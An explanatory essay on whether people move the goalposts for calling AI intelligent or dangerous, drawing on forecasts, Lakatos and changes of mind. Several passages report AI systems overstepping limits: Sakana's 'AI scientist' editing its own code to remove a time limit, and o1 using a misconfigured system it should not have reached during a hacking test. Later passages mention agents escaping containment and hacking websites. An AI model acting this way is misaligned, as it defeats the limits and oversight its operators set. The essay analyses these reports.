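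Chess is the usual example. For decades people thought that playing it well required deep insight. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics replied that it had merely searched through millions of positions a second. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson describes how attention then moved to the board game Go and, after AI won at that, to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had bet the computer scientist Ernest Davis $100 that AI would win gold by 2026, and a model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

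Aaronson also proposed a thesis that he was willing to call falsifiable, despite "several weasel phrases". It holds that AI built by present methods will, within years, match or beat the best humans at any contest that has objective rules, wasn't designed to tell people from machines, and provides enough examples of play for an AI to study. The thesis has no deadline, so a human victory could not conclusively refute it. But it implies that AI will pass the replacement tests too, which people who change the test from chess to Go to mathematics rarely predict.

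Deep Blue's critics had a point, however, because the program could play chess and do almost nothing else. Its success showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, and someone who drops a test for that reason has learned from the result.

### From "intelligent" to "dangerous"

In 2024 Scott Alexander asked whether people were changing the test for "dangerous" AI once systems met it, as they had with "intelligent". His Astral Codex Ten essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* begins with two systems that had apparently escaped their limits.

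Sakana, a Japanese startup, built an "AI scientist" that formed hypotheses about a computer program, tested them and wrote up the results. Experts found its papers trivial and poorly reasoned. Nobody had tried to stop the system from changing its own code, and when it could not finish a paper in the time allowed, it edited the code to remove the limit. Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the incident, explained that the system's coding tool showed a language model an error and prompted it for a fix. The error in this case was that time had run out, so the model removed the time limit.

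Strawberry was OpenAI's name for the model it released as o1. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file, but they had set up the test wrongly, so the file was out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the computer that it should not have been able to use, and used it to create a new test environment containing the file. OpenAI called this benign but acknowledged "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning that the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible. Alexander was less impressed, because people had told the model to hack and had not told it to leave their own systems alone.

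Alexander compares these reactions with the history of tests for intelligence. Besides chess, he mentions Alan Turing's proposal that a machine which passes for human in conversation can think, and the Winograd schema, a test of whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. AI has passed or nearly passed these tests, and few people concluded that it was intelligent. He offers three explanations:

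- It is unexpectedly easy to imitate intelligence without having it, as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA did.
- People's egos are so fragile that they will never credit a machine with intelligence.
- "Intelligence" is a meaningless concept, because any intelligent process looks like search, statistics or pattern matching once somebody understands it.

Alexander endorses all three explanations. A single advance usually looks to him like a mere trick, but the advances together make the dismissals look like culpable goalpost-moving. On reflection, he favours the idea that the concept is empty. The explanations call for different responses. If imitation is easy, testers should write stricter tests. If the problem is pride, they should keep the old tests and change their minds. If the concept is empty, they should leave the word out of their criteria.

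He then writes that people in 2010 would have called an AI dangerous if it lied to users, did things its creators had not programmed and did not want, edited its own code to gain power, or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done all of these, and every case was boring once explained. Alexander counts chatbots' invented facts as lies, for example, but nobody thinks they are malicious. He imagines a future in which everybody knows that AI systems sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and regards this as one more problem for the cybersecurity department. He worries that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He can't say that this reaction is wrong, since it would have been silly to live in fear of GPT-4 for making up references, but it makes a red line very hard to draw.

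Some reactions to the rogue agents of 2026 resemble this future. In an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, called the fear that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He named cybersecurity among the risks that deserve attention. He may be right, but his answer is very close to the one Alexander predicted.

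In *What I'm Reading* on Rad Geek People's Daily, the blogger Rad Geek replied that a concept can be complex without being empty. "Intelligence" may be what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept. Wittgenstein used the example of "game", a word that is useful even though chess, football and patience overlap in various ways but may have no single feature in common. The parts of an intelligent system also need not look intelligent. Rad Geek did agree with Alexander that moving goalposts are a serious problem, which should make people think harder before they propose a decisive test.

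The reply applies equally to danger, because a dull explanation does not make a behaviour safe. Removing a time limit is harmless in a program that writes bad papers, but the same response to an obstacle could be disastrous in an AI that runs a power station, even if the explanation is identical. Koppel's account is a good reason not to fear Sakana's system, but it does little to justify ignoring the same behaviour in more capable ones.

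### Questions to ask about a new test

Four questions help to separate a justified revision from an evasion:

1. Did the AI reach the marker by a route that bypassed whatever the marker was supposed to reveal?
2. Did the person give their reason for changing the test before they knew the result?
3. Is the new test riskier than the old one?
4. Did any of the person's beliefs change?

Deep Blue is a clear case of a bypass, in which a system meets a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. If chess was a proxy for general intelligence, anyone could check whether the program had any, and it did not. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case. It lets an outside force act on the fluid, which the official problem permits, but which Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls a "controversial loophole". People who care about fluids may reasonably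 want a solution without the force. But if the test was meant to show whether AI could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians, the loophole matters much less, because mathematicians could have used it too.

On 3 September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao used the Navier–Stokes problem to illustrate how AI could damage a field. His example, in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (Tao, 2026), was a company that runs an enormous search in private and solves the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI announced its proof five days later. Rumours were already circulating, but Tao clearly did not invent his objection to explain away the announcement. But he was questioning the value of such a proof, which gives no reason to doubt the ability of the AI that found it. Marcus and Brundage also rewrote the proof task in their bet before the result was known, and did so by agreement.

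It is also a good sign when people turn down evidence in their favour. Many readers were disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025 and moved towards the view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will take decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed that view, told these readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they might have misunderstood it. Since the two researchers did not treat a weak model as support for their view, they can more fairly discount a strong model as evidence against it.

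A test is risky if it could easily go against the person who proposes it. Someone who replaces "AI will not solve a famous problem" with "AI will not truly understand mathematics" has made their position safer, because no observation would clearly contradict the new claim. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. Both points are sound. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Hassabis had already proposed a standard like Ord's, that AI should "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis", and expected this in three to five years. This standard would be a risky test if it had a date and judges.

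Anyone who withdraws a test also has to give up any reassurance they took from it. Suppose a sceptic lowers their probability of catastrophe from 2% to 0.3% because no AI has written a good novel by the deadline. A year later an AI writes one, and the sceptic decides that novels have nothing to do with danger. Then the earlier lack of a novel wasn't evidence of safety either, and the sceptic should go back to 2%.

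Small changes in belief also add up. If five independent markers each have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, meeting all of them multiplies the odds by about 7.6 and raises a 2% belief to 13%. A person who dismisses each one as minor will still be at 2%. This may explain Alexander's impression that the whole series of dismissals looks culpable even though each one looks reasonable. In practice the markers overlap, so the correct figure would be lower than 13%, but seldom as low as 2%.

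### Progress and degeneration

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of when scientists may protect a theory from failed predictions. In 1970 he argued that they should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters will not give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail.

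A programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. Newton's supporters did this when they assumed an unknown planet and found Neptune. Edmond Halley also used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit what they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Its followers had expected revolution to come first in the most industrialised countries, and when it came in Russia instead, they adjusted their theory to explain why.

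On this account, a single changed test proves very little, and the pattern over several years is much more informative. Lakatos also thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme for a while, since it might recover, as long as they did not hide its poor record.

### A sceptic's record

Marcus has made enough public statements to be judged this way. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the sort of mathematical progress that followed. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The day after OpenAI announced its unit-distance result, Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called it "clearly impressive" and advised people to read the fine print. After the Riemann proof in November, he objected that the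 AI had not worked alone.

That objection is fair, and the demand isn't new, since his 2024 bet with Brundage already required AI to write books with "little or no human involvement". But the objection doesn't apply to the unit distance result. By November, "Can AI prove something important alone?" was no longer a risky test, because AI had already done so in May.

Marcus has also long argued, more broadly, that neural networks need to be combined with systems that follow explicit rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he reads recent progress as support for this theory and as vindication of an Apple study in which language models could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks but broke down with many. To be progressive in Lakatos's sense, the theory has to predict what models without such rules will fail to do, and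 by when. OpenAI's gold-level olympiad run in 2025 counts against the boldest version of the theory, because the model had no tools.

Marcus has made other risky forecasts. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in the bet by the end of 2025, which was correct according to *2025 in AI predictions*. His record is mixed, with good forecasts about AI's general unevenness and poor ones about mathematics. These forecasts have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, a concern Marcus takes seriously.

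### A danger that did not arrive

Brundage, his opponent in the bet, made a forecast on the worried side that seems to have failed. He wrote in 2025 that it seemed to be the year when AI would have capabilities that "could cause a very serious incident", with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. *2025 in AI predictions* rates the forecast "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it had come true.

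Brundage could reply that he had forecast the capability, not the incident, since his original forecast said "could". He could add that in 2025 Anthropic was unable to rule out that one of its models had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. But a forecast about what *could* happen is very hard to falsify, because a year without an incident doesn't contradict it. A better forecast would name an evaluation and the score a model would have to reach.

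A year without a serious incident should also reduce the worry of anyone who expected one. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI was on a dangerous course, and that a serious incident in 2025 had a 60% chance on that course and a 2% chance otherwise. After a year without one, their 20% should have fallen to about 9%. If they now say that incidents were never likely so early, they should explain why they used to think otherwise.

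Schwartz (2026), in *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had feared AI would replace people and now finds them harder to replace than he expected. Altman named the fear and said it had not come true, as the fourth question requires. However, this was an easy admission for him to make because he sells AI to employers.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If this hasn't happened by November 2027, that will be some evidence against his view but won't refute it, since he thought it more likely not to happen. Someone who is now evenly split between his view and one that gives the event a 2% chance should then lower their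 confidence in his view from 50% to about 40%. Christiano and his critics would do well to agree now on what counts as slowing down, because otherwise almost any delay at an AI company could serve as an excuse.

### How the forecasts did

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

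| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | It did so in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | They passed $100 billion a year in July |
| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI reliably does software tasks that take a person three hours | It reached that level in April |
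| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September |
| AI company leaders | Various advances within six months | Most took six to 18 months |

"Reliably" here means that the AI succeeds 80% of the time. Todd includes his own mistakes, such as giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. He had not been sure that the faster progress of 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

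Forecasters did better in other reviews. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were also close on most other benchmarks, though they underestimated AI's hacking ability by 20 percentage points. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the predictions it collected overestimated AI progress. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025.

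These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the reviews cover different people. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges that anyone who makes a bold public forecast about next year probably expects fast progress. Todd instead relied largely on surveys and panels. The errors in mathematics also differed in size, with McLau about eight months too early and the median AI researcher 28 years too late.

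The superforecasters' errors go back at least to 2022, when a tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that participants underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, the superforecasters most of all. Yet the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well over all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, including those on other subjects. The superforecasters' weakness therefore seems specific to AI. This is a good reason to discount their dates for AI milestones, but a weaker reason to discount their low estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which depend mainly on what they think will happen after AI becomes powerful.

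### Changing one's mind about what?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the clearest case of someone changing his mind. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much, did not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. By November 2026 the models were doing this in mathematics. Earlier that year Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

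He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does well. Developers can measure whether a change makes a model better, so an AI can try enormous numbers of ideas and keep what works. As evidence that this has begun, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who argued that the hard part is defining a measure that an AI cannot game. Patel's suggestions include how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, and a harder version of Hassabis's general relativity test, with a cutoff of 1700 instead of 1911. He concedes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A sceptic could turn that remark into a good test, since video editing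 is ordinary paid work.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, saw the same results and still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, disagreed about whether AI that improves its own software will soon surpass every human expert. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He hasn't changed his test, because he never said that a theorem would prove him wrong about this. In 2025 he gave about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, which fits a median of 2040 fairly well.

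These views about capability and timing leave much of the question of danger open. If Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on how likely such an AI would be to cause a catastrophe, moving from 20% to 50% on timing would multiply Erdil's estimate of a catastrophe by this route by 2.5. But if one of them thought such an AI had a 10% chance of turning on people and the other thought 50%, that would add a further factor of five. They did disagree about how well future AI will treat people and how much it matters that present models mostly seem nice, and no theorem can settle those questions.

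Others did become more worried about danger itself. Fernando Borretti, a programmer, went from optimist to "doomer". *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) sets out what he used to believe on each point, why, and what changed. One of his fears is that if people are no longer needed as workers or soldiers, they can no longer resist a government by withdrawing their labour. A new theorem supports this fear only indirectly, by making it more likely that AI will do such jobs better and more cheaply than people.

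In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) changed his mind about both AI's capability and its danger. He recalls that sceptics like him used to say they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. He condemns the "neverending shell game" in which people deny ever having doubted the latest achievement and say they will take notice only at the next one. The mathematics is evidence of capability and the escaped agents are evidence of how AI behaves, so he has better grounds for alarm than someone moved by the theorems alone.

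His test has changed too. In 2023 he wanted to wait for actual harm, but his alarm in 2026 is based on escapes and theorems. He recalled the old sceptics' list only after its items had come true, and he has not said how much each one changed his view.
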